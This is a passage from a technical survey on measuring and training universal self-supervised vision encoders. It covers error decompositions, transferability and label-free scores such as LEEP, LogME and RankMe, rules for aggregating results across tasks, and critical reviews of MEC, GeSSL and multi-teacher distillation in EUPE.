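- **Approximation error** is what remains when a network of the same architecture trains with labels on the task itself. They estimate it from that network's error on its own training images.
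- **Usability error** is the increase when a self-supervised encoder with a linear probe replaces the supervised network, still on images that the probe trained on.
- **Probe generalisation error** is the further increase on images that the encoder trained on but the probe did not.
- **Encoder generalisation error** is the further increase on images that neither of them trained on.

The four parts add up to the ordinary test error. Dubois and colleagues applied the method to 169 self-supervised vision models on ImageNet and studied the effect of 30 design choices. Usability and probe generalisation accounted for most of the error. Progress over the years had come mainly from reducing usability error, which left probe generalisation as the largest part.

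One series of encoders in their results shows how the parts can move in opposite directions. All figures are percentages of images.

| Encoder | Epochs | Approximation | Usability | Probe generalisation | Encoder generalisation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 0.85 | 8.23 | 21.52 | 3.28 | 33.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 400 | 0.85 | 9.46 | 18.90 | 3.43 | 32.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 800 | 0.85 | 11.16 | 16.42 | 3.37 | 31.79 |
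| ResNet-50, double width | 100 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 27.17 | 3.06 | 30.71 |
| ResNet-50, double width | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 22.04 | 3.54 | 26.06 |

(The parts for the wider network add up to 0.26 more than the total, probably because the table shows a slightly negative usability error as zero.)

Longer training lowered the ResNet-50's total error by only two points, because it cut probe generalisation error by five but raised usability error by three. The wider network, with 4,096 features, has no usability error but the largest probe generalisation errors. This is partly because its probe has about four million weights and ImageNet has only 1.28 million training images, so the probe can fit nearly all of them whether or not the features are good.

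This trade-off explains why the ranking of two encoders can reverse as labels increase. Probe generalisation error matters most when labels are scarce, so an encoder with fewer effective features can perform better than another with ten labels per class but worse with a thousand. The published decomposition covers only ImageNet, and studying universality would require repeating it on every task.

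### Estimating transfer without full training

An engineer with a hundred candidate encoders may not want to train even one head for each. LEEP, the "log expected empirical prediction" of Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, uses the classifier that the model already has. It runs the new images through the old classifier, counts how often each old class goes with each new label, and uses the resulting table to make predictions:

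$$\mathrm{LEEP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_{z}\hat P(y_i\mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\Big)$$

Here $\theta(x_i)_z$ is the probability that the old classifier gives to old class z for image $x_i$, and $\hat P(y\mid z)$ is the table's probability of the new label y given z. Suppose the old classes are "flower" and "animal" and the new ones are "rose" and "cat". If the old classifier gives every rose 0.9 for flower and every cat 0.8 for animal, and the two are equally common, the table's probability of "rose" is 0.82 given "flower" and 0.11 given "animal". Each image's correct label then gets a probability of about 0.75, and LEEP is −0.29. Guessing, with a probability of 0.5 for each label, would give −0.69.

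Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between LEEP and accuracy over 200 random subsets of CIFAR-100's classes. But they kept the model fixed and varied the task from 2 to 100 classes, and tasks with fewer classes tend to have both higher accuracy and higher LEEP, whatever the features. When every task had five classes and 50 images per class, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. They also ranked nine models on CIFAR-100, which is closer to choosing an encoder. LEEP predicted the results well when they retrained only the head, but not after fine-tuning.

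LEEP has a more basic limitation because it relies on the pretrained model's classes, and an encoder trained by matching views has none. According to *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025), a variant called N-LEEP can handle self-supervised models because it replaces the original classifier with a Gaussian mixture, a soft form of clustering.

LogME needs only features and labels. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, treat the labels as numbers that a linear model predicts from the feature matrix F, and compute how probable the labels are when averaged over all possible weights w:

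$$\mathrm{LogME}=\frac{1}{n}\max_{\alpha,\beta}\;\log\int p(w\mid\alpha)\,p(y\mid F,w,\beta)\,dw$$

The parameters α and β set the typical size of the weights and the amount of noise. Averaging over w favours features for which many values of w work reasonably well, whereas using only the best w would give high scores to features that fit the labels by accident. For classification, You and colleagues repeat this for each class, labelling images of that class 1 and the rest 0, and average the results.

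"LogME: Practical Assessment of Pre-trained Models for Transfer Learning" compares LogME with fine-tuned accuracy using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top models. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For ten supervised networks on nine datasets, τ was at least about 0.5 and mostly 0.7 to 0.8. Computing LogME for one network and dataset took 50 seconds, while fine-tuning with a search over 49 settings took 161,000 seconds.

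There was much less evidence for self-supervised models. Kaichao You and colleagues tested LogME with three versions of MoCo and one SimCLR model on identifying aircraft types, and with only the MoCo models on locating simple shapes. LogME ranked the models correctly both times, even though the correct order differed between the tasks. Random guessing would do this about once in 144 attempts, but seven results are too few to show how well LogME works in general.

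Later tests disagree sharply about LogME. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports a τ of about 0.83 for it on two sets of surgical videos. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) reports average weighted τ values of −0.24 and −0.32 for LogME in two groups of experiments, and 0.98 and 0.93 for LEEP in the same groups. It recommends running a nearest-neighbour classifier on the new labels, which is already one of the standard tests of self-supervised encoders.

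One reason for the disagreement is that small choices in the test set-up change which score looks best. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022) compared scores across 715,000 variations of the set-up. GBC consistently beat H-score on Cityscapes, a segmentation dataset of street scenes, but the reverse was true on ADE20K. GBC fits a Gaussian distribution to each class in feature space and measures how much the classes overlap (*Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, 2026).

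Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, found that the usual benchmarks use unrealistic collections of models, and that the same models tend to lead across datasets. A simple rule that ignores the dataset can therefore beat the sophisticated scores. Comparisons of backbones that mix architectures and training sets have the same weakness.

### Scores that need no labels

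RankMe, by Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, estimates how many independent directions the features use. Stack the features of N images into a matrix Z, compute its singular values σ, which measure how far the features extend in each direction, and divide them by their sum to get shares $p_k$. Then

$$\mathrm{RankMe}(Z)=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big)$$

With four features, RankMe is 4 if all four directions have equal shares. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, RankMe is 1.18, although the matrix still has rank 4. The idea rests on Thomas Cover's theorem that points in more dimensions are easier to separate with a linear classifier. It also matches Dubois and colleagues' condition that ideal features span many dimensions.

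Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on the output of the projection head for 25,600 training images. They compared it with the linear-probe accuracy of 110 models from five training methods, on ImageNet and ten other datasets. Within a method, models with a higher rank usually did better, and choosing settings by RankMe instead of ImageNet labels lost little accuracy. They describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, since the VICReg model that was best at classifying car types did not have the highest rank. They also advise against using RankMe to compare different methods.

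A study of universality needs to rank published encoders across methods, and RankMe does this badly. Its score can't exceed the number of features, so a wider network can score higher just for being wider. *IdEst* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight DINOv3 is a clear outlier compared with the much smaller ViT-L version, even though their ImageNet accuracies are similar.

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested several such scores on 260 supervised and self-supervised vision models. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each score and the accuracy of a linear classifier. They computed RankMe on the encoder's output because public models usually come without the projection head.

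| Dataset | RankMe | RankMe divided by number of features | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Dividing RankMe by the number of features removes its positive correlation with accuracy on every dataset. Much of its apparent success therefore probably came from larger networks being better. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe the surface on which the features lie, estimated from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. A lower value goes with higher accuracy. It was the most reliable score in the study, but it predicted little for scenes and satellite images, and its reliability varied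 with the architecture and training objective.

None of those datasets involves a dense task. In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested label-free scores on segmentation, which is one, as part of their work on the decline in segmentation quality during long training. For each of 16 self-supervised methods, they took checkpoints every ten epochs and measured how well the scores ranked them by segmentation quality on four datasets. The table shows the average Kendall's τ.

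| Score | Original version | Version computed on patch features |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| LiDAR | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| Dense structure estimator | – | 0.57 |

LiDAR is a successor to RankMe that counts only the directions of variation that help with the pretext task. *LiDAR* (2023) reports that the metric predicted linear-probe results well where RankMe did poorly. On segmentation, the original version of LiDAR ranked checkpoints in roughly the wrong order. This fits DINOv3's training, where ImageNet accuracy kept rising while segmentation got worse.

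Dai and colleagues' own score, the dense structure estimator, groups patch features into clusters without labels and computes

$$\mathrm{DSE}=M_{\text{inter}}-M_{\text{intra}}+\lambda M_{\text{dim}}$$

The first term is the average distance from a patch to the nearest other cluster's centre, the second is the average spread within a cluster, and the third is RankMe for patches. A τ of 0.57 means the score puts about 78% of checkpoint pairs in the right order. The score uses 2,048 unlabelled images and about 1% of the computing time that a supervised check takes.

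Choosing checkpoints this way raised segmentation mIoU by 3.0 points on average. Much of that comes from MoCo v3, which collapsed late in training and gained up to 36 points. The other 15 methods gained about 2.0 points on average. For DINO, τ was close to zero on three of the four datasets, which is a concern because the strongest recent encoders descend from it. The weight λ depends on how much the terms vary across all the checkpoints being compared. The score therefore suits choosing a checkpoint from one run, but the test doesn't show that it can rank different encoders.

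### Combining the tasks

A universality score also needs a rule for turning results on many tasks into a verdict. Suppose encoder A has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 on three tasks and encoder B has 0.35 on each. If the losses are error rates, all the common rules apply:

| Rule | Encoder A | Encoder B | Better encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of losses | 0.90 | 1.05 | A |
| Mean accuracy | 70% | 65% | A |
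| Mean log-odds of accuracy | 1.18 | 0.62 | A |
| Average rank | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |
| Worst loss | 0.70 | 0.35 | B |

A is the better choice for someone who will use the encoder on many tasks like these, and B is better for someone who doesn't know which task will come up and needs to avoid failing on it. Universality, in the sense of coming close to the best model on every task, depends on the worst case, but most benchmarks report an average.

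Averaging also weights tasks implicitly. According to *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), averaging scores assumes that all the tasks' metrics are of the same kind. *The Benchmark Lottery* argues that tasks with more room for improvement count for more in a plain mean. The forty-task study used log-odds, which partly correct this for accuracies near 100% but have no natural meaning for a depth error in metres.

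Average rank works with any metric, so *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses it for a benchmark that mixes mIoU with pixel errors. But ranks ignore the size of the differences between models and, like normalised scores, depend on which other models are in the table. Adding two weak encoders with losses of (0.9, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.6) to the example moves A from second to fourth on the third task. A's average rank becomes 2.00, and B now wins with 1.67, although neither A nor B has changed.

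No method based on ranks alone can avoid every such problem. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) surveys research that applies Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections to benchmarks, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With three or more models, if a rule always places one model above another when every task does, and orders each pair of models only by how the tasks rank those two, then it must copy the ranking of a single task. The theorem doesn't apply to rules that use the size of the losses, but those rules need losses on a comparable scale.

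### Regret

The worst loss has its own defect, since some tasks are harder than others for every model. Suppose the best possible losses on the three tasks are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30, and a new encoder C has losses of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40. C's worst loss is higher than B's, but only because the third task is hard. Subtracting the best possible loss gives the regret:

| Encoder | Regret on task 1 | Regret on task 2 | Regret on task 3 | Worst regret |
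|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

C is now clearly the most universal of the three. For log loss, regret on a task is the excess log loss, so a representation is universal to within ε exactly when its worst regret is at most ε.

Information theorists use the same standard in universal prediction, a field that Merhav and Feder surveyed in 1998. They look for one predictor that does nearly as well on every possible source of data as a predictor designed for that source. For example, if a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, always predicting 50% gives a regret of 0.37 nats per flip. A predictor that starts by giving each possibility equal weight and updates the weights after every flip has a total regret of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many flips there are. Over 100 flips, that is less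 than 0.007 nats per flip.

A head that learns a task from labels resembles the updating predictor, and its share of the regret shrinks as labels accumulate. Surplus description length, with ε set to the best possible loss, is the total regret over all labels. A frozen encoder does not update. If it gives red and green flowers the same features, the regret on a colour task stays the same for every image however many labels arrive, so the surplus is infinite. The analogy with universal prediction therefore holds for the head but fails for information the encoder has discarded.

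### A checklist for universality reports

A report that calls a representation universal should state:

- **Task family:** the tasks and image sources, the reason for choosing them, and any overlap with the pre-training images. "Ten ultrasound segmentation tasks from hospitals absent from pre-training" is specific enough to test.
- **Head:** its type and size, the layer it takes features from, whether the encoder stays frozen, and how many settings the researchers tried.
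- **Label budget:** the number of labels per task, including those used to choose settings. Losses at several budgets, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 labels per class, would reveal encoders that swap places.
- **Reference model:** the model whose loss counts as the best available on each task, with its training data and label budget, and whether it is a specialist or a known optimum.
- **Way of combining:** the rule, the metric and weight for each task, and the full table of results by task, so that readers can apply a different rule.

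## Training methods that aim at universality

The scores described so far measure an encoder after training. Some researchers have instead tried to train encoders to do well on many tasks at once. Maximum entropy coding (MEC) replaces the usual loss with one that depends less on a particular pretext task. GeSSL keeps the loss of an existing method and changes how training updates the weights. Multi-teacher distillation trains one encoder to copy several specialist models. A fair test of any of these methods compares encoders trained with and without it under the same conditions, and checks whether it helps most on the tasks where the encoder trained without it did worst.

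### Maximum entropy coding

Liu and colleagues argue that every pretext task biases the features. Telling whole images apart, for example, produces features that suit classification better than detection and segmentation. To address this, they apply the maximum entropy principle, which is to choose, among all the probability distributions that fit the known facts, the one with the largest entropy, because it adds no further assumptions. Here the known fact is that two views of one photograph should have matching features, and subject to that, the features should vary as much as possible.

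The entropy of a set of long vectors is hard to estimate, so they use a substitute from data compression. It is the number of bits needed to store the features if the decoded vectors may be wrong by at most ε on average. For m images with d features each, stored as the columns of a matrix Z, the coding length is

$$L=\frac{m+d}{2}\,\log\det\Big(I_m+\lambda Z^{\top}Z\Big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{d}{m\epsilon^2}$$

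Here $Z^{\top}Z$ is a table of the similarities between every pair of images, and $I_m$ is the identity matrix. The determinant (det) is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, which grow with how far the features extend in each direction. Suppose there are two images with feature vectors of length 1, and λ is 0.5. If both images have the same features, the table has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so the determinant is (1 + 0.5 × 2) × (1 + 0.5 × 0) = 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. If their features are unrelated, both eigenvalues are 1, so the determinant is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and its logarithm is 0.81. Features that use more directions take more bits to encode. RankMe measures a similar property after training.

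A large coding length is useless on its own, because random features would also have one. MEC therefore takes one copy of Z from each of the two views and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MEC}}=-\mu\,\log\det\Big(I_m+\lambda Z_1^{\top}Z_2\Big),\qquad \mu=\frac{m+d}{2}$$

In the flower and dog example, views of the same photograph have a similarity of 0.9 and views of different photographs 0.1. With λ still 0.5, the determinant is 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 and its logarithm is 0.74. The logarithm would rise to 0.81 if matching views were identical and the flower and dog were unrelated, so training makes views of the same photograph more similar and views of different photographs less similar.

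Determinants of large matrices are slow to compute and can be numerically unstable. Liu's team avoids them with the series log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …, which also works for a matrix C = λZ₁ᵀZ₂:

$$\log\det(I+C)=\mathrm{Tr}(C)-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(C^2)+\tfrac{1}{3}\mathrm{Tr}(C^3)-\dots$$

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the flower and dog, the running total is 0.900 after one term, 0.695 after two, 0.758 after three and 0.736 after four; the exact value is 0.742. In timing tests on larger matrices, computing four terms was more than 50 times faster than computing the determinant, with errors below 0.5%.

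The series converges only if the spectral norm of C is below 1. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever ε²/d, a rescaled version of the permitted error, is above 1, but their best results used 0.06. At that setting, features collapsed to a single vector would give C an eigenvalue of about 17 and the series would diverge, while features spread evenly over 1,000 directions would give eigenvalues of about 0.02. The approximation is therefore safe only once the features have spread out. In practice the series converged over a wide range of settings, with a gradual warm-up at the start of training.

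### SimSiam and Barlow Twins as shorter series

Keeping only the first terms of the series gives losses close to those of older methods. The first term adds up the similarities between the two views of each image, which is what SimSiam maximises. This term does not penalise collapse, where all images get the same features. For two images whose views match perfectly, with λ at 0.5, it equals 1.0 whether the images have identical or unrelated features. SimSiam therefore needs an asymmetric design to avoid collapse. Adding the second term lowers the total to 0.5 for identical features but only to 0.75 for unrelated ones, so maximising the total now favours unrelated features.

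For Barlow Twins, the derivation starts from the fact that Z₁ᵀZ₂, a table of images, and Z₁Z₂ᵀ, a table of features, have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The determinant in the loss is therefore the same for either table. Let C now be the d-by-d table of features, multiplied by λ. If C is symmetric, which is roughly true because both views come from the same random augmentations, the first two terms of the loss rearrange to

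$$-\mathrm{Tr}(C)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(C^2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2\Big]-\frac{d}{2}$$

The two sums are the two parts of the Barlow Twins loss, agreement between views and decorrelation, although Barlow Twins weights them and scales the features differently.

If this account is right, adding terms to the series should improve the encoder. Liu and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 encoders trained for 100 epochs. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 70.0% with one term to 70.3% with two, 70.5% with three and 70.6% with four or five. Going from one term to four also raised COCO detection by 1.5 AP. Since only the number of terms changed, this is the best evidence that the entropy objective itself helps, and that it helps detection more than the gain in probe accuracy would suggest.

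The three extra terms of the series explain only part of MEC's lead over older methods. They added 0.6 points, while the full method beat SimSiam by 2.5. The one-term version should behave like SimSiam, yet it scored 70.0% against SimSiam's 68.1% at the same training length, so the other 1.9 points or so must have another source. One candidate is the moving-average encoder, which MEC borrows from methods like BYOL. Removing it lowered MEC's score by 1.6 points, to 69.0%.

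### How even MEC's results are

For each test, the table compares MEC with the best other self-supervised method in the same paper. The first row is for 800 epochs of training. The tracking rows use the same measures as the earlier tracking comparison and give results for the better of the encoder's last two stages.

| Test | MEC | Best other self-supervised method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
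| ImageNet probe (%) | 74.5 | 74.3 (BYOL) | +0.2 |
| 1% of ImageNet labels (%) | 55.9 | 55.0 (Barlow Twins) | +0.9 |
| 10% of ImageNet labels (%) | 70.3 | 69.7 (Barlow Twins) | +0.6 |
| VOC detection (AP) | 57.5 | 57.4 (MoCo v2) | +0.1 |
| COCO detection (AP) | 39.8 | 39.3 (MoCo v2) | +0.5 |
| COCO object outlines (AP) | 34.7 | 34.4 (MoCo v2, SimSiam) | +0.3 |
| Tracking a single object (AUC) | 62.3 | 62.2 (MoCo v1) | +0.1 |
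| Video segmentation (J) | 62.0 | 62.6 (InsDis) | −0.6 |
| Tracking people, boxes (IDF1) | 75.0 | 75.6 (SimCLR) | −0.6 |
| Tracking people, outlines (IDF1) | 70.7 | 70.6 (MoCo v1) | +0.1 |
| Tracking poses (IDF1) | 74.1 | 74.3 (Barlow Twins) | −0.2 |

Liu and colleagues report that MEC ranks first on four of the five tracking tasks, counting a task if MEC leads on any of its measures. On pose tracking, for example, MEC switches people's identities least often but has a slightly lower IDF1 than Barlow Twins. On the single measure the table gives for each task, MEC ranks first on two tasks, each time by 0.1 points. The table also leaves out two models from the original UniTrack study that beat MEC on some tasks. SeLa-v2 did better on single-object tracking, and VFS did better on video segmentation and on tracking people by both boxes and outlines.

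A universal representation must come close to the best model on every task, and MEC does this better than its ranks imply. It is never more than 0.6 points behind the best model in this table, while its strongest rival changes from row to row. The differences are small, though, and the rival encoders trained for different lengths of time, so retraining them could change the ranking in several rows.

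MEC also keeps the augmentations, so it removes little of the bias from the choice of views. None of these tests depends mainly on colour or uses specialist images such as tissue slides.

MEC acts directly on the features, so it can also supplement an existing loss. On CIFAR-10, adding it to SimCLR raised linear-probe accuracy by 2.3 points and increased computing time by about 5%.

### GeSSL

GeSSL is also an addition to existing methods. Qiang, Wang and colleagues, who proposed the σ-measurement, built it around the same KL divergence. Training treats each batch as a task and repeats three steps:

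1. Starting from the shared weights, the model makes K updates on one batch, using the loss of the method it extends, such as SimCLR's.
2. It makes λ further updates on that batch. The state it reaches becomes a fixed target, and the KL divergence measures how far the predictions after K updates are from the target's predictions.
3. The shared weights change in the direction that lowers this divergence, which means working out how the starting weights affect the result of the K updates.

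Qiang and colleagues use K = 1 and λ = 10, where λ is a number of updates and is unrelated to the λ in MEC. The shared weights therefore move towards a starting point from which one update achieves what now takes eleven. MAML, the meta-learning method, has a similar aim.

The σ-measurement compares a model with an optimal one, but GeSSL has no optimal model to copy. Its target is the model's own state after ten more updates on the same loss. No batch trains the model to tell a red flower from a green one, so moving towards the target does not restore the colour information.

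A model with a single weight shows what the three steps do. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the model predicts a normal distribution whose mean is the weight. The variance is 1 on batch A, which makes it easy to learn from, and 10 on batch B, so each update on B changes the weight much less. In the last two rows, a positive number means that the shared weight moves up, towards A's best value.

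| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight for the batch | 1 | −1 |
| Weight after 1 update | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weight after 11 updates (the target) | 0.69 | −0.10 |
| Pull on the shared weight in ordinary training | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Pull on the shared weight in GeSSL | 0.53 | −0.009 |

Ordinary training pulls the shared weight ten times harder towards A than towards B. GeSSL pulls it 56 times harder, because ten more updates barely change the predictions on batch B, leaving only a tiny divergence to reduce. In this example, the method favours the task that the model learns quickly. A real network has millions of interacting weights and might behave differently, but none of the three steps is designed to give more weight to a task where the model is behind.

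### The size of GeSSL's gains

Qiang and colleagues report improvements when they add GeSSL to existing methods. The table shows the results for SimCLR, with MEC's scores for comparison.

| Test | SimCLR | SimCLR with GeSSL | MEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet probe, 200 epochs (%) | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.9 |
| 1% of ImageNet labels (%) | 48.3 | 50.4 | 55.9 |
| COCO detection (AP) | 37.9 | 39.6 | 39.8 |

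Tracking scores also rose. An intervention that improves classification, detection and tracking together is more interesting than one that improves only probe scores, because the methods compared earlier often gained on one task and lost on another.

But the comparison seems to set new GeSSL encoders against scores from several earlier papers instead of controls trained for the experiment. The COCO and tracking baselines match scores Liu and colleagues had already published. The SimCLR probe and COCO figures are the same as in Chen and He's 200-epoch reruns, and the figure for 1% of labels is the one from SimCLR's original, much longer training. Training details alone could account for a gain of 1.7 AP on COCO, since changing only the optimizer moved one of Huang and colleagues' scores by more than that.

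GeSSL's gains may also come from extra computation. With K = 1 and λ = 10, each batch needs eleven ordinary updates before the shared weights are updated once, so an epoch of GeSSL takes far more computation than an epoch of SimCLR. In Chen and He's reruns, training SimCLR for 400 epochs instead of 200 raised its probe score by about as much as GeSSL did. A comparison using equal computation would show whether GeSSL offers more than longer training does.

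Even if the gains are real, they may reflect better training overall rather than more even performance across tasks. MEC's scores can serve as a rough reference, though MEC is not the best possible model on any of these tasks and its encoders were trained under different conditions. GeSSL closed 89% of SimCLR's gap to MEC on COCO, where SimCLR was only 1.9 AP behind. It closed 39% of the gap on the probe and 28% with 1% of the labels, where SimCLR was 7.6 points behind. GeSSL therefore closed the smallest share of the gap where the gap was largest. A proper test would compare the drop in the largest excess log loss across tasks with the drop in the average.

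### GeSSL's theorem and the search for replications

Qiang and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee for the method, a theorem that equates the change in the model's parameters with a difference between two KL divergences. As written, the theorem sets a vector, with 23 million entries for a ResNet-50, equal to a single number. The equation would make sense for a change in the loss, which is also a single number, and a result of that form could show that the update lowers the loss when the difference is negative.

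The sign then determines whether an update improves the model or makes it worse. The proof changes a sign between steps without explaining why. This might be a fixable slip, but the published proof does not establish the guarantee. Like the argument from meta-learning, a corrected proof would still cover only tasks that resemble the training batches.

No independent group seems to have published a replication of GeSSL's results. The nearest follow-up, *Exploring Transferability of Self-Supervised Learning by Task Conflict Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues), also builds several self-supervised tasks during training, and defines transferability as how well a representation learned on one task supports the objective of another. But Wang and Qiang co-wrote both papers, so the follow-up is not an independent check.

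### Copying several specialists

Another route to universality starts from models that are already good at different tasks. In multi-teacher distillation, one student encoder learns to reproduce the features of several frozen teachers on the same unlabelled images. Zhu, Suri and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (EUPE) to make encoders small enough for phones and similar devices, which cannot run a separate specialized model for each task.

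The student has three teachers: PEcore, the caption-trained encoder that did well on ImageNet and badly on dense tasks; PElang, a version of PEcore adapted to work with language models; and a DINOv3 model with 840 million parameters. The student is trained without labels, but it is not purely self-supervised, because two of its teachers learned from captions.

For each teacher i, a small adapter network converts the student's class token and patch features into vectors of the teacher's size, $z_i^c$ and $z_i^p$. The loss compares them with the teacher's own, $\bar y_i^c$ and $\bar y_i^p$:

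$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\cos}(z_i^c,\bar y_i^c)+0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\cos}(z_i^p,\bar y_i^p)+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth-}L1}(z_i^p,\bar y_i^p)\Big]$$

The cosine losses compare the directions of the vectors, while the smooth L1 loss compares their values. The bars mark features that Zhu and colleagues have standardized by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, one teacher's class token would usually dominate the loss, because teachers' features differ greatly in size.

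Training has three stages. A large "proxy" model with 1.9 billion weights first learns from all three teachers. The student, a Vision Transformer with 86 million weights, then learns from the proxy alone for 390,000 steps on images of 256 by 256 pixels. In the last stage, the student trains for another 100,000 steps, during which it and the proxy receive the same image at randomly chosen sizes of 256, 384 or 512 pixels.

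All encoders in the comparison below are frozen ViT-Bs. RADIOv2.5 and DUNE are earlier encoders trained by multi-teacher distillation. Two rows come from attaching each encoder to a language model and asking the combined model questions about images. SPair measures how well the features match corresponding points on two objects of the same kind, such as the left ears of two cats.

| Test | EUPE | Best specialist | RADIOv2.5 | DUNE |
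|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet k-NN (%) | 84.1 | 83.2 (SigLIP 2) | 81.9 | 42.5 |
| Questions about text in images, TextVQA | 50.4 | 51.6 (SigLIP 2) | 47.0 | 41.7 |
| General questions about images, GQA | 67.3 | 65.9 (DINOv3) | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| Matching points, SPair | 51.3 | 51.3 (DINOv3) | 48.7 | 39.4 |
| Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) | 0.391 | 0.373 (DINOv3) | 0.435 | 0.375 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU, %) | 52.4 | 51.8 (DINOv3) | 49.0 | 40.9 |

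EUPE beat every specialist on six of the 11 tests, tied on one and came slightly behind on four. No specialist performs as evenly across the tests. For example, DINOv3 scores only 42.7 on TextVQA, and PEcore scores only 37.4 on ADE20K. Among the encoders trained to be universal, EUPE comes closest to meeting Qiang and colleagues' definition of universality.

However, the reference models are also small. EUPE's own 1.9-billion-weight proxy reaches 87.0% on ImageNet k-NN and 55.9 on ADE20K, so an encoder that matches the best specialist of its size still falls short of larger models. Zhu and colleagues also used these tests to compare teachers, training stages and loss weights, and they added PElang because earlier versions did badly at reading text. EUPE's scores therefore show how evenly an encoder can perform across a known family of tasks, but not how it would do on tumours or tracking.

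DUNE shows how much the choice of task family matters. *DUNE* (2025) reports that one encoder can match top models at reconstructing a scene from two photographs and at perceiving human bodies in 3D, while keeping much of DINOv2's general ability. Its teachers include specialists in those 3D tasks. In the comparison above, DUNE is better than EUPE at depth but scores half as well on ImageNet k-NN. Part of its weakness comes from the test, which discards the adapter networks that DUNE's own evaluation keeps. Zhu and colleagues give this as the reason its ADE20K score is lower than the published one. EUPE was never tested on the 3D tasks that DUNE was designed for.

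### Where distilled encoders still trade one task for another

Zhu and colleagues attribute EUPE's success mainly to the large proxy, on the grounds that a small encoder lacks the capacity to combine several teachers directly. They trained versions that skip some of the stages:

| Training | ImageNet k-NN (%) | TextVQA | SPair | Depth error | ADE20K (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three teachers directly, one image size | 84.0 | 46.8 | 35.1 | 0.616 | 41.9 |
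| Proxy, one image size | 84.0 | 48.3 | 41.0 | 0.557 | 43.3 |
| Proxy, several image sizes | 84.3 | 49.5 | 53.3 | 0.388 | 52.0 |
| Proxy, one size and then several | 84.1 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 0.391 | 52.4 |

The proxy helped, especially with matching points, but it added only 1.4 points on segmentation, while training on several image sizes added about 9. No model in the experiment learned from the three teachers directly at several sizes, so the results cannot show that the proxy is necessary for good dense features. The ImageNet scores are nearly identical in all four rows, although the segmentation scores vary by more than 10 points.

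Adding another good teacher can make the student worse. SigLIP 2 is good at answering questions about images, yet adding it to PEcore and DINOv3 lowered the student's TextVQA score from 48.6 to 44.8. Adding PElang instead raised it to 50.4. Zhu and colleagues suspect that two caption-trained teachers of the same kind don't combine well. The weight given to each teacher also matters. When the student learned directly from the three teachers, doubling the weight on DINOv3's patch features improved image classification and dense prediction but lowered TextVQA, while removing those features made segmentation worse and reading better.

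Some of this conflict seems to come from limited capacity. In the 1.9-billion-weight proxy, adding PElang raised TextVQA from 56.2 to 58.6 but increased the depth error from 0.332 to 0.390. A 7-billion-weight proxy, which also had a larger DINOv3 teacher, did better on both, with a TextVQA score of 59.7 and a depth error of 0.305.

The improvement didn't carry over fully to the small student. An 86-million-weight encoder trained from the 7-billion-weight proxy was slightly better at segmentation and matching points, but its TextVQA score fell from 50.4 to 48.5. Zhu and colleagues think the teacher and student may differ too much in size, and suggest passing the features through a model of intermediate size.

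The same limit appears with a smaller student. At 21 million weights, EUPE does worse than DINOv3 on all three dense tasks, with a depth error of 0.455 against 0.404, and worse than PEcore on TextVQA, scoring 44.1 against 47.0. Its TextVQA gap to the best specialist grows from 1.2 points at 86 million weights to 2.9 at 21 million. EUPE is still more even across tasks than either specialist. DINOv3 scores 41.7 on TextVQA, and PEcore scores 33.7 on ADE20K, where EUPE scores 46.6. A small encoder like EUPE can therefore be a reasonable compromise for a device that must handle every task, but a specialist would be better for a device with only one.
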